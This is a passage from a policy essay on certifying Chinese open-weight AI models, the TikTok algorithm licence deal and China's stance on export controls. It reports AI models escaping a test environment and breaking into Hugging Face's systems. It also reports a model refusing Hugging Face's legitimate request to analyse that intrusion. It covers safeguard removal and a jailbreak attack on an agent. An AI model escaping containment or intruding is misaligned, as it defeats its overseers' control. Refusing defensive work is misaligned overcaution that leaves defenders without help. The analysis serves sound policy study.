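The auditor would also want a different test. This one was Moonshot's own, and the unrestricted version scored close to the maximum, so the test is of little use for judging the hardest attacks. The choice of test matters a lot. In the British and American assessment, the earlier Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%. But TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reported that K3 couldn't run its own code in any of 41 tasks involving the Chrome browser's JavaScript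 engine, while the strongest comparison models did so in 20 on average.

The hardest decision is where to set the pass mark. Moonshot says it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". ABC Color's *La china Moonshot dice que ha limitado capacidades de ciberataque* (2026) adds that the company considers K3.1 Pro less able to find security flaws than other advanced models. This relative standard allows a dangerous model as long as a more dangerous one exists, so the limit would rise with every release by a less careful competitor. In September an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, the company behind GLM-5.2, could build complete attacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. That release alone would allow many other models to meet Moonshot's standard.

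An absolute standard would be more sensible for a certificate. The standards body might fail any model that can take over a typical company's network without human help, regardless of what other models are available. But this would also keep useful models from defenders. When an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test in July, Hugging Face asked a closed American model to analyse the intrusion. The model refused because the request looked like hacking, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 on its own machines.

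The auditor must also decide whether to count safeguards, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests. Counting them is reasonable for a closed model, because the developer controls every copy. But anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so the auditor should test it with its refusals removed.

### Why a certificate may not last

A certificate applies to the version of a model that the auditor tested. Once the weights are public, anyone can train the model further and distribute the result under another name. The House committees estimate that removing the safeguards from Zhipu's model costs a few thousand dollars in computing. In some cases, removing safeguards takes minutes. MacCarthy himself describes a researcher who asked a Chinese model without safeguards how to make poliovirus and got an answer.

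Moonshot's method of keeping hacking material out of training should be harder to undo than training a model to refuse, because the model has less hacking knowledge to unlock, though somebody with enough computing power could still train it on that material later. A host can check that its file is identical to the certified one, but any change, even a harmless one for customer service, makes it a different file. Requiring a new audit for every derivative would mean auditing thousands of models built on Qwen alone, while letting derivatives inherit the certificate would extend it to versions that nobody had tested.

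The same limit would apply if regulators wanted to withdraw a model. They could order a closed model off the market and its developer could shut it down, but they could only tell hosts to stop offering an open one. UK AISI concludes that once developers release a model's weights, they permanently lose the ability to withdraw it or improve its safeguards.

MacCarthy replies that people can also remove the safety features of closed models, by fine-tuning or distillation, and that this is no reason to exclude models from certification. His reply is convincing for accidents. Security researchers say Kimi K3 escaped its test environment, and an ordinary company downloading the certified version of a model would benefit if an auditor had looked for such behaviour. But certification does little to prevent deliberate misuse, because an attacker won't choose the certified version. Two of the three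 dangers on MacCarthy's list, cyberattacks and bioweapons, mainly involve deliberate misuse.

An auditor could narrow the gap by trying to restore the dangerous ability before deciding whether to certify the model. For K3.1 Pro, this would mean training a copy on hacking material with a fixed budget and certifying the original only if the copy stayed below the limit. The test would be expensive, and a budget that is fair today would be too small in a year or two, but it would assess the version of the model an attacker is likely to have.

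### Protectionism

American AI companies would benefit greatly from a safety rule that keeps out cheap foreign models, so suspicion of such a rule is reasonable. CAISI, the tester, has also given people reason to doubt its neutrality. When it published its DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

Even so, the security findings were serious. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round refusals, compared with 8% for the American models.

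Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* argues that published tests should provide the grounds for restrictions, and that Washington should "degrade" China's AI developers. Beijing would have good reason to treat an audit under that policy as part of that effort. But the essay's suggestion that allied governments test models jointly would help MacCarthy's plan, because a failing grade would not rest on Washington's word alone.

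MacCarthy defends the plan on the grounds that every model takes the same test. That is necessary but may not be enough to make the plan fair, because the leading American models are mostly closed and the Chinese ones mostly open. A rule that counts a closed model's safeguards and ignores an open model's would fail more Chinese products, though for a sound technical reason. The fairest check would be to compare the treatment of K3.1 Pro with that of an American open-weight model with the same results. The American review apparently exempts both at present.

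### Auditors and company secrets

Open weights make part of an audit easy. Researchers anywhere can inspect an open-weight model and check it against a standard without trusting its maker, as The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) points out. The security company Irregular published results from its hacking tests of Kimi K3 in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. But the weights don't reveal the training data or how the developer built the model, and an auditor searching for a hidden backdoor might want both.

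Certifying a closed American model is more difficult. OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer. CAISI's experts found two new flaws and combined them with another technique to build an attack that could have let an intruder control the computers the agent was using. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) rightly presents this as a success. But if a Chinese auditor had found the same flaws, it would briefly have had a working attack on an American product.

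Washington would almost certainly refuse that kind of access, and Beijing would be just as wary of American auditors in Moonshot's offices. As a practical compromise, each country's auditors could examine its own companies by a common method and send the other side only the results. This would protect secrets, but each government would have to trust the other's auditors. Each could at least repeat the tests on open models. American developers would have to offer something extra, perhaps supervised testing through an ordinary user's connection.

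### Copies outside the large hosts

MacCarthy argues that a ban would work better than people expect, because users get weights from platforms like Hugging Face or run them on clouds owned by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. A banned model would still circulate underground, but ordinary companies wouldn't want it.

His argument is strongest for very large models. At one byte per parameter, the weights of K3.1 Pro would take up about three terabytes, requiring more than 20 Nvidia H200 chips just to hold them. Compression would reduce that, but few people could run the model at home. His argument is weaker for smaller models and for attackers with their own servers or a willing foreign provider.

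Large hosts aren't ready for the job either. Microsoft says in its documentation that it hasn't evaluated the models it doesn't sell directly, which include the Chinese open-weight ones, and it leaves safety testing to the customer. Strict liability might make the large cloud providers drop Chinese models. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, warned that this would drive startups to "sketchier providers". The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* also raises two cases that a rule for hosts wouldn't obviously cover: a company running a Chinese model on its own servers, and an American derivative hosted in Europe.

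MacCarthy accepts that foreign sites are the real problem and proposes cooperating with China, as the US already does against child-abuse networks and online scams. The comparison is only partly convincing, because neither government has a stake in a scam centre, whereas Beijing would have to stop one of its leading companies from publishing its best product. Beijing would at least have the legal means to do so, because under the October draft a model as large as K3.1 Pro could need a Chinese licence before its weights went abroad, and Beijing could make passing a safety test a condition of that licence.

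## The TikTok deal as a negotiated arrangement for a commercial algorithm

The US and Chinese governments have already approved terms for running one Chinese company's AI in the American market. That AI is the recommendation algorithm of TikTok, the short-video app that Friedman used as a warning. It decides which video each user sees next and learns from what they watch, follow and comment on. Beijing-based ByteDance owns the algorithm, and a new joint venture has run it in the United States under licence since January 2026.

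### From a forced sale to a licence

Trump first tried to ban TikTok in August 2020. American officials feared that Chinese law could force ByteDance to hand over data about Americans, and that Beijing could use the app to influence them. TikTok says the Chinese government owns no shares in ByteDance. That may be true of the parent company, but Legis1 notes that a firm backed by China's internet regulator owns 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary and has a seat on its board.

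In April 2024 Congress gave ByteDance until 19 January 2025 to sell TikTok's American business. After that, app stores and hosting companies that carried TikTok would risk fines of up to $5,000 per user. The law exempted only a "qualified divestiture". No foreign adversary could control the app, so any Chinese stake had to stay below 20%, and the American business had to end any "operational relationship" with ByteDance, including cooperation in running the recommendation algorithm and any agreement to share data. An appeals court upheld the law that December as a defence against foreign influence and data collection, Fortune (2024) reported, and the Supreme Court also upheld it two days before the deadline.

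After returning to office, Trump delayed enforcement five times. In *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security*, an executive order of 25 September, Trump (2025) listed the first four delays and added a fifth, of 120 days, to 23 January 2026. The law allowed a single extension of at most 90 days, and only if the president certified to Congress that binding sale agreements existed. In *Procedural Motions (1) for Leave to File Amended Petition*, a court filing against the deal, Tan, Reid and Doe (2026) argue that every delay was illegal because Trump never made that certification.

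American and Chinese trade negotiators had agreed in Madrid on the outline of a settlement ten days before the September order. TikTok signed binding agreements with the main investors in December, and the deal closed on 22 January 2026, one day before the last delay ran out. A White House official said both governments had approved the deal, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *TikTok seals deal for new U.S. joint venture to avoid ban* (2026). Trump thanked Xi, who he said "could have gone the other way".

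Xi could block a sale of TikTok's algorithm. A few weeks after Trump's first attempt at a ban in 2020, Beijing had added personalised recommendation technology to the list of technologies that need a Chinese export licence. Washington could shut the app down, but it couldn't make Beijing approve a sale. Perry World House noted that Chinese statements had also ruled out American control of TikTok. Licensing the algorithm avoided this problem because ByteDance could keep the technology while someone else ran it in America.

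The export rules probably weren't the only reason for choosing a licence. ByteDance uses the technology in other markets and had a commercial interest in keeping it. Gordon (2026), in *Why China’s ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal*, observed that the deal looks a lot like a plan ByteDance had proposed years earlier.

### Who owns, runs and inspects what

The venture described the division of work in its closing announcement, Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*. An internal TikTok memo from December, reported by TechInformed, breaks down the shares in more detail.

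| Part of the business | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Shares in the venture | Oracle, Silver Lake and MGX: 15% each; other new investors: 5%; affiliates of existing ByteDance investors: 30.1%; ByteDance: 19.9% |
| Recommendation algorithm | ByteDance owns and licenses it; the venture retrains, tests and updates it |
| American users' data | The venture, in Oracle's American cloud |
| Review of the source code | The venture, with Oracle's help |
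| Content moderation | The venture |
| Advertising, e-commerce, marketing and links to TikTok abroad | American companies belonging to TikTok's global business, which ByteDance owns |

ByteDance and affiliates of its existing investors together hold half of the venture. Several of those investors are American firms that don't answer to Beijing but benefit when ByteDance does well. MGX, one of the three lead investors, is from Abu Dhabi. The seven-member board is mostly American and includes Shou Chew, the chief executive of TikTok's global business.

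The arrangement includes retraining the recommendation algorithm on American data. Like a language model, the algorithm has learned weights as well as code, and retraining changes only the weights. If the old system had learned to suppress videos about the Uyghurs, for example, retraining from scratch might remove that bias, but some of it could survive if the venture started from ByteDance's existing weights. Retraining wouldn't remove a hidden rule in the code.

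Someone therefore has to read the code as well. Trump's order requires "trusted security partners" to monitor software updates, algorithms and data flows, and to report to the attorney general. Oracle, the venture's security partner, also hosts the data, owns 15% of the venture and has an executive on the board, so it would lose money if an inspection held up the product. To address this kind of conflict, the order calls for an agreement between certain investors and the government committee that reviews foreign investment. The agreement is meant to give the investors a financial reason to comply, but the order doesn't explain how it would do so.

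### Does the licence leave ByteDance with influence?

The legal objection is that the deal depends on a licence for the recommendation algorithm, while the 2024 law forbade cooperation on that algorithm. Edward Markey, a Democratic senator who had opposed the law as rushed, still thought the deal broke its spirit, "if not the letter". In a letter to the venture's chief executive in May 2026, Markey (2026) asked whether ByteDance had copied the code over once or would go on monitoring it. The answer matters because the venture could in time learn to run and change a complete copy alone, but would have to inspect every update if it needed regular ones from Beijing.

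That inspection is difficult. TikTok's algorithms have an estimated two billion lines of code, and a Justice Department official told the appeals court in 2024 that Oracle estimated a review would take three years. Even then, he said, the review could not show that the features served only benign commercial purposes. Markey described a hypothetical case in which ByteDance disguises a malicious change as an urgent security fix. The venture would have to either install it at once or leave users exposed while engineers read the code. The deal's defenders also have to explain why Trump adopted code review as a safeguard a year after the government itself had argued that it was inadequate.

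Trump's order maintains that no forbidden relationship remains, because the venture will operate the algorithm and make the decisions on moderation. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel gave the fullest defence on 16 July, in *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026). It addressed a narrower question, whether an older law still banned TikTok from government devices, and concluded that the law no longer did. That law covers apps that ByteDance, or a company it owns, has "developed or provided". In the office's view, the venture now provides the app, and ByteDance no longer counts as its developer because the venture is retraining and updating the most important component. The office also interpreted "owned" to mean control, which a shareholder with 19.9% doesn't have.

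The point about development is weak, because by the same reasoning Deep Cogito's adaptation of DeepSeek V3 would have no Chinese developer either. The point about ownership is better, at least for data, since a minority shareholder can't order the venture to send its records to Beijing. But a licensor's influence comes through the code it supplies, and it would have that influence even if it owned no shares. Mike Masnick (2026) of the technology blog Techdirt objected that a plain reading of the older law still covers the app. He also thought the original alarm about TikTok was baseless, and cited how easily it faded as evidence.

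The legal advisers also relied on practical safeguards described in a letter from the venture's own general counsel. According to the letter, American data stay in Oracle's cloud, ByteDance's staff may not access them directly, and outside experts audit the security programme. The advisers conceded that different facts could call their reading of "owned" into question.

### How the arrangement has worked in 2026

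Within days of the closing, some users found their feeds full of irrelevant foreign videos, and others couldn't search for certain topics. The venture blamed an outage at an Oracle data centre. The problems look more like the result of a difficult move between computer systems than of political interference, but they were a poor start for a company whose main task is to look after the algorithm.

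The most detailed claims about the separation come from John Doe, the pseudonym of a former employee who joined the lawsuit in March. The other two petitioners own shares in TikTok's American competitors. Doe alleges that:

- the venture has too few engineers to maintain the app and depends on ByteDance's;
- it uses ByteDance's software for daily work and shares its legal and personnel staff;
- its data scientists write searches of American data with ByteDance staff, some of them in China, and often send the results back to ByteDance for testing.

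Doe lost his job in the reorganisation and holds ByteDance stock, so he has a grievance as well as inside knowledge. The filing also claims that both big app stores listed a ByteDance subsidiary as the publisher of the American app, which is easy to check. In 2024, TikTok had told the same court that new engineers would need years to learn the code and would need ByteDance's software tools, which it said the law prohibited.

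Doe's account doesn't necessarily contradict the general counsel's letter, because a rule against direct access would still let an American employee run a search and send the totals to Beijing. Totals are less sensitive than individual records, but the example shows that what a safeguard prevents depends heavily on its exact wording.

The government asked the court in May to dismiss the lawsuit, arguing that the petitioners had filed too late and lacked standing, according to MLex's *Trump administration moves to dismiss case over TikTok divestiture deal* (2026). A dismissal on those grounds would leave the question of the licence open.

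A Politico investigation published on 9 October supports part of Doe's account. According to Menow's *TikTok vendu aux Américains* (2026), it found that American employees were still working regularly with ByteDance's international teams on new features, moderation and the detection of dangerous content, and were still using Lark, ByteDance's internal messaging system. Lark had been one of the Justice Department's main complaints in 2024, when the department told the court that staff had sent American users' data through it, according to Tucker (2024). Employees now have instructions not to share sensitive information through certain internal tools. Menow cautions that the investigation found no proof that the Chinese authorities have access to American data or control the recommendations.

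The separation is therefore incomplete, but nobody has shown that the gaps have caused the harm Congress feared. This is only mildly reassuring, because subtle manipulation of a feed would be hard to detect from outside. The executive branch seems satisfied with the arrangement. *Rescission of M-23-13* (Vought, 2026) lifted the budget office's ban on TikTok on government devices on 10 August. Congress is less satisfied. The venture's security chief withdrew from a House committee event in August, and the company is due to face questions about the algorithm and its data protection on 15 December, according to Kommersant's *The Information*.

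### Would it work for a frontier model?

Perry World House's essay treats the deal as a sign that the Trump administration accepts more commercial cooperation with China on AI. The deal is at least evidence that both governments can approve detailed terms for a commercial system. They also agreed on a form of second-grade technology sharing (models and research), though the technology went from China to America. Beijing's draft export controls of October 2026 would give it a similar veto over some large AI models, so Beijing might again find a licence easiest to approve.

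A closed Chinese model could run in America on much the same terms, with an American company hosting it and checking the updates. But open-weight models already run without sending data to China, so a similar deal would add little for them beyond the code review.

A reverse deal, in which a Chinese-owned venture ran Claude in Shanghai, would be much harder. Anthropic would have to put the model's weights in a Chinese data centre, where someone might copy them. The US government would almost certainly refuse, because Claude might help someone plan a cyberattack. TikTok's algorithm is valuable but doesn't raise that concern.

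The safeguards are also a poor fit for a frontier model, because they deal with who can see the data and who can shape the feed rather than with what the model can do. A model that can help make a pathogen would be just as dangerous with American shareholders, and moving it to Oracle's cloud wouldn't remove that ability. Retraining it on American data wouldn't reliably remove it either. Reading the source code would reveal even less than it does for TikTok, because a language model's abilities lie mostly in its weights. An inspector would have to test the model's behaviour, as MacCarthy proposes.

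ByteDance agreed to the deal under a law that threatened to cut off its roughly 170 million American users, but the settlement still came more than five years after the first attempted ban. Playtech's *TikTok în mâini europene, cu tot cu algoritm, după modelul Trump* reported that German and Austrian officials called on 26 November 2026 for European owners to take over TikTok's European business, including responsibility for the algorithm and its updates. The European Union, by contrast with the United States, has not decided to require a sale, and TikTok has dismissed the idea as unfounded.

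A commercial control framework would need both governments to place obligations on their own companies, which neither did in the TikTok deal. The deal binds one Chinese company in one market and places no obligations on American developers. The parties could also settle it privately, with a licence whose terms Markey was still asking to see four months after the closing. A framework for every developer would need public terms, because companies would have to know the rules before they built their products.

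## China's call to end technology restrictions

A framework that binds every developer needs Beijing's consent, and commentators on US-China cooperation on AI often assume that Beijing would want technology in return. Chinese officials do complain about technology, but three different demands tend to be confused. The first is that Washington end its restrictions on what Chinese companies can buy. The second is that all countries, especially poorer ones, have access to AI. The third and most ambitious would be that the United States hand over core technology, such as the weights of its best models or the methods for making advanced chips.

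Chinese officials have often asked for an end to restrictions, usually in general terms. They also ask for open access, and *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xinhua, 2025) calls AI an "international public good". The request for core technology doesn't appear in the foreign ministry's account of the Geneva talks, in Xi Jinping's main speech on AI, or in the reported remarks of Premier Li Qiang and China's ambassador in Washington. The closest official wording is a pledge about what China itself will do. *China champions open AI co-op at Wuzhen Summit* (Tao and Yin, 2026) reports that Li promised in November 2026 that China would promote "technology transfer and knowledge sharing".

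Ending the chip controls would share the most valuable kind of technology with China, but through ordinary sales, and Nvidia would keep its designs. Lately, the people pressing hardest for those sales have been Americans, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Lisa Su of its rival AMD, who both want their Chinese customers back. *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that when Trump and Huang pushed this year for Nvidia's H200 to return to the Chinese market, Beijing resisted and later let a few companies buy limited numbers. Proposals to share more than goods, some as ambitious as a joint laboratory, come from private authors.

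### The Geneva meeting of May 2024

China raised its complaint about technology restrictions at the first official US-China talks on AI. Biden and Xi had agreed at their summit in Woodside, California, in November 2023 that government experts should meet to discuss the risks of advanced AI. American officials wanted to prevent a miscalculation that might lead to an unintended conflict, and they ruled out technical collaboration, according to *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement*. The Chinese foreign ministry announced a broader agenda of technological risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). The last item was broad enough to cover the grievances that each side raised.

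American and Chinese officials met on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, which included officials from the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls. Yang Tao of the foreign ministry led the Chinese delegation, with officials from the science and industry ministries, the economic planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

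According to the American account, *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (Watson, 2024), the two sides explained how they approach AI safety and manage AI's risks. The Americans said that AI systems must be safe, secure and trustworthy for countries to enjoy their benefits, and that developing countries should benefit too. They wanted to keep communication open as part of managing competition. They also raised concerns about "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China). Watson didn't specify the misuse, as the Associated Press noted in PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*.

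The Chinese foreign ministry published its account on a social media channel, and the newsletter Geopolitechs translated it. Yang's delegation presented China's principles, including that AI should put people first, and asked for the United Nations to lead its governance. China was willing to work with others, including the United States, on a widely accepted global framework and standards. China also "expressed a stern stance" on American restrictions and pressure in AI.

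Each government published only its own complaint. Watson doesn't mention export controls, and the Chinese ministry doesn't mention misuse, though both called the exchange constructive. The Chinese embassy was milder still in public. In the remarks quoted in IT Brew's *The US, China, and the great AI race*, its spokesperson Liu Pengyu talked about a shared responsibility to lead the development of AI and didn't mention restrictions.

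Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times that the Americans had arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese side soon turned to export controls. According to The Korea Times, former Biden officials made a stronger claim, that the Chinese tied progress on AI safety to the unwinding of those controls. The Chinese readout confirms that China complained about the controls, but the evidence that it made their removal a condition for progress comes only from the American side.

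The meeting ended without decisions or a joint statement. *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (China-US Focus, 2024) described this as the expected result. RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, called the line about restrictions a key point of the Chinese readout and thought that talks on AI could not be fully separated from the rest of the US-China relationship.

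American participants and officials still disagree about why the Chinese behaved as they did. Biden's former adviser Jake Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese leaders were less preoccupied than Americans with artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. He said they were more interested in using AI in factories and services, so talk of losing control of it seemed abstract to them. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that they were that uninterested or unaware of the risks. The newspaper also described a pattern in earlier negotiations, such as those on China's entry into the World Trade Organization, in which Beijing presented itself as the weaker party and won concessions.

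Sullivan and Remler could both be partly right, since officials may find a risk remote and also see an opportunity to bargain. The link to export controls seems never to have been absolute, because six months later Xi joined Biden in the understanding on nuclear weapons while the chip controls were still in place. Limits on commercial AI would burden Chinese companies in a way that the nuclear commitment did not, so Beijing would have most reason to insist on a trade there.

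### Xi's Shanghai speech and a new organisation

By summer 2026, China had made the complaint part of a broader appeal to the rest of the world. On 16 July, foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said China strongly opposed technological blockades in AI, according to Sputnik's *China Opposes Technical Blockade in AI* (2026). Xi was less direct when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai the next day.

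In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) objected to American policy without mentioning chips or export controls. In a passage on security, he asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI" and putting one country's security above that of others. He later said that AI should be a symphony of international cooperation and not one country's solo performance. He named the United States only once, as the place where young scholars had first proposed the idea of artificial intelligence 70 years earlier.

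Xi was clearly referring to the US, but the headline of the Associated Press report *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (Ng and Chan, 2026) went further than his speech in saying that he had chided the US for its "curbs on tech sharing". Xi encouraged "open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" as a general principle and never asked Washington to share anything in particular.

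In the speech, China made specific offers of its own to developing countries. Over five years it would provide 5,000 places in AI training programmes and seminars. It would also build centres for applying AI with regional groups such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and give 30 countries access to an AI system that warns of dangerous weather. These offers are modest compared with giving away a frontier model, though Chinese companies were already giving away their own models. Xi wanted the offers to prevent "new historical injustice in AI", by which he meant poor countries missing this technological revolution.

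The organisation he praised in the speech is aimed at the same audience. The day before the speech, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai, according to the Shanghai government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China with the UN Secretary-General present. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the members, which also include Pakistan and Kazakhstan. The agreement commits them to international cooperation that keeps AI "beneficial, safe and fair", in the Chinese government's published wording.

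George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng and Chan that WAICO could be seen as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on the supply chains behind AI. Unlike WAICO, Pax Silica includes Japan, Britain and other allies with advanced industries. WAICO may help its members adopt AI, probably Chinese AI, but it has no power over American export licences.

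The specialists in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* mostly took the offer seriously. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China called WAICO a way of pushing developing countries towards Chinese technology. She found the offer more attractive than most of China's earlier attempts at such organisations, which have not been very successful, but she wanted to see a broader range of members before believing in it. Johanna Costigan doubted that Beijing would put its stated respect for diversity above its politics. She found it hard to imagine Beijing supporting Taiwan's work on its own language model, which is intended to reduce the island's dependence on Chinese ones.

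In the speech, Xi also called for constant improvement of measures "to forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies wrote in the same forum that this was his first known reference to that risk in connection with AI, though she wasn't sure he meant what Western safety researchers mean by it. Chinese officials had reportedly dismissed the subject in Geneva two years earlier. Xi still objected to American restrictions, but he did not make either point conditional on the other.

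### The "iron curtain" and the September summit

Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, told Newsweek before the May 2026 summit in Beijing that the world did not want an "Iron Curtain" in AI or attempts at "technological enclosure". In the same interview, he said he hoped the United States would completely remove its unilateral tariffs "and other restrictive measures", as reported in Xinhua's *Interactions between heads of state provide irreplaceable strategic guidance for China-U.S. relations*. This is about as explicit as the official request gets, and he made it while discussing trade, before he turned to AI. *World does not want 'AI Iron Curtain', China's Communist Party mouthpiece says* (Tian, 2026) reports that after the summit the party newspaper People's Daily repeated the "Iron Curtain" phrase and called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation.

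Private conversations that month were blunter. Mark Beall, the Pentagon's first director of AI strategy and policy, met party advisers, laboratory directors and security strategists in Beijing. He wrote in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* that they always complained first about export controls, then about limits on remote access to computing power, and then about the blacklisting of Chinese companies. After that, they asked to shift the conversation from competition to managing risk. Beall favours tighter export controls, so he had no obvious motive to make his hosts sound flexible. His account suggests that by 2026 the Chinese side would open with these complaints and then be ready to discuss other matters.

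The September summit in Washington fits this reading. The two governments agreed on the dialogue and the incident channel, but the list in Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) does not mention export controls. Kyle Chan of Brookings found the silence "especially strange" because Xi had regularly raised the controls with Biden. According to The Korea Times, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that nobody had brought them up at the AI safety talks before the summit.

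Chan's explanation is that China has become more confident in its own chips. The research firm TrendForce expected Chinese suppliers to take nearly 80% of the domestic market for AI servers in 2026, and the share of Nvidia, AMD and other foreign suppliers to fall from 34% to 21%. The Chinese government wants its companies to buy from Huawei, so it has less reason to ask for Nvidia chips. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group offered a more political explanation, that neither government can be seen at home to concede anything on the subject.

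Greer said that the American side had excluded all export controls related to national security from the trade talks. If so, they could not have appeared in a list of agreed outcomes, whatever China wanted. The silence about export controls in the AI talks is better evidence that Beijing changed its approach, although it relies on an American official's account.

In another interview with Newsweek four days after the summit, Xie said the two countries should install "guardrails and brakes" rather than race each other or draw an iron curtain, according to UDN's *喊話中美應為AI安護欄 陸駐美大使：非搞競賽、拉鐵幕*. He wanted the two sides to draw on each other's strengths instead of guarding against each other. He also listed China's "right to development" among four red lines that the United States must not challenge, according to am730's *習特會｜駐美大使重申「四條紅線」 台灣問題列首位*. On the day of the interview, Trump said he didn't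 intend to work with Xi on governing AI because he wanted to keep the American lead.

Xie's main evidence was Hugging Face's use of a Chinese open-weight model after the July break-in. He concluded that open source and openness "do not create insecurity", as quoted in *China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI* (2026). The incident shows that defenders benefit from a capable model they can run themselves, but it can't support such a general conclusion, because attackers would also value a model that doesn't refuse requests about hacking.

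At an internet conference in Wuzhen on 3 November, Li Qiang opposed a "digital iron curtain" and the "overgeneralization" of national security, according to Sputnik's *China Opposes Creation of Digital Iron Curtain* (2026). He added that China would respect every country's legitimate cybersecurity concerns. In saying so, he accepted that some restrictions are justified, which leaves the dispute over which ones.

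The clearest Chinese statement on core technology comes from outside the government and contrasts with Beijing's call to end restrictions. Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a state-linked research institute, has written that neither side need share model parameters or core technologies. Liu can't commit Beijing to anything, but an analyst at such an institute is unlikely to concede in print something that his government regards as essential. This would also be a small concession for China, because Chinese companies already publish the parameters of many of their best models. It would mainly reassure Americans who fear that any cooperation on safety will end with a demand for the weights of Claude or GPT.

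### Why safety rules look like a way to stay ahead

The slogans reflect a serious argument for why a country in second place in AI should distrust safety rules. This argument has two parts, and the chip controls strengthen both.

Rules written by the leading country can preserve its lead. If the United States and China had agreed in May 2026 that nobody else could build a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, American companies would have kept the benefits of such a model and Chinese companies could never have had them. A pause that looks equal can have a similar effect. If both countries stopped training larger models for a year while the export controls continued, American companies could keep buying advanced chips and Chinese companies could not, so the gap would be wider when training resumed.

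Americans who favour slowing down have given Beijing some grounds for this suspicion. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that democracies can slow their AI development only as much as their lead over China allows, so they should "keep democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible". In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and she inferred from American policies that the implicit answer was "the larger, the better". On that view, tighter export controls are a precondition for safety. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the United States will slow down only once China is far enough behind.

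The history of arms control doesn't reassure everyone in Beijing either. When Beall mentioned how long Washington and Moscow had taken to build nuclear coordination, his counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

The other part of the argument is that the chip controls weaken China's incentive to accept limits on AI. A country that can't buy the best chips has less to lose by refusing limits, because the other side is already withholding the main thing it could threaten to take away. The controls also make some limits harder for China to accept. According to The Wire China, Chinese policymakers value open-weight models partly because they reduce the effect of the controls. A Chinese company that can't get enough chips to serve customers around the world can publish its model and let them run it on their own machines. A strict rule on open weights would therefore take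 away one of China's main ways of coping with the shortage, and Beijing would lose more by agreeing to it if the shortage got worse.

Beall would answer that denying China chips gives Washington leverage, and he blames the failure at Geneva on a lack of leverage. But his plan keeps tightening export controls whatever Beijing does about safety, so Beijing couldn't gain access to chips by cooperating and would have no reason to cooperate for their sake.

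Still, the argument doesn't apply to every safety rule, because much depends on where the limit falls. A rule that applies only above a high level of capability or computing power will usually reach the leader first. Until late October 2026, no released Chinese model was thought to have used more than 10²⁶ operations in training, and the largest used about a fifth of that, according to ChinaTalk. Compulsory tests above that threshold would have applied to American companies and left Chinese ones free to catch up. Beijing's problem is with limits that the leader has already passed, or with tests whose pass mark the leader controls. This gives it a reason to want to help write the rules. Wang Yi asked for this in October when he proposed that the two countries discuss "globally-applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI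 development, governance* (2026).

China also has its own reasons to want some limits. A runaway hacking model can harm a Chinese bank as badly as an American one, whoever makes the chips. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group wrote in the DigiChina forum that Chinese decision-makers had treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant, low priority when Chinese models lagged, and became more forthcoming as the models approached the frontier. This supports the Chinese claim that a country near the frontier is readier to discuss limits. But China approached the frontier with the controls in force, so lifting them was not necessary to make it more forthcoming.

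The argument is a good objection to a freeze that the leading country designs for its own benefit, but a weaker reason to delay a jointly written test for bioweapons. The September agreements suggest that Beijing recognizes this distinction.

### China's own draft controls

On 16 October 2026, seventeen days after Xie's interview, China's commerce and science ministries proposed restrictions of their own. Their draft would add 40 technologies to China's list of those under export controls, banning exports of 14 and requiring a licence for the other 26. Of the 40, 23 concern AI, including large models, AI agents, chip design and computing clusters.

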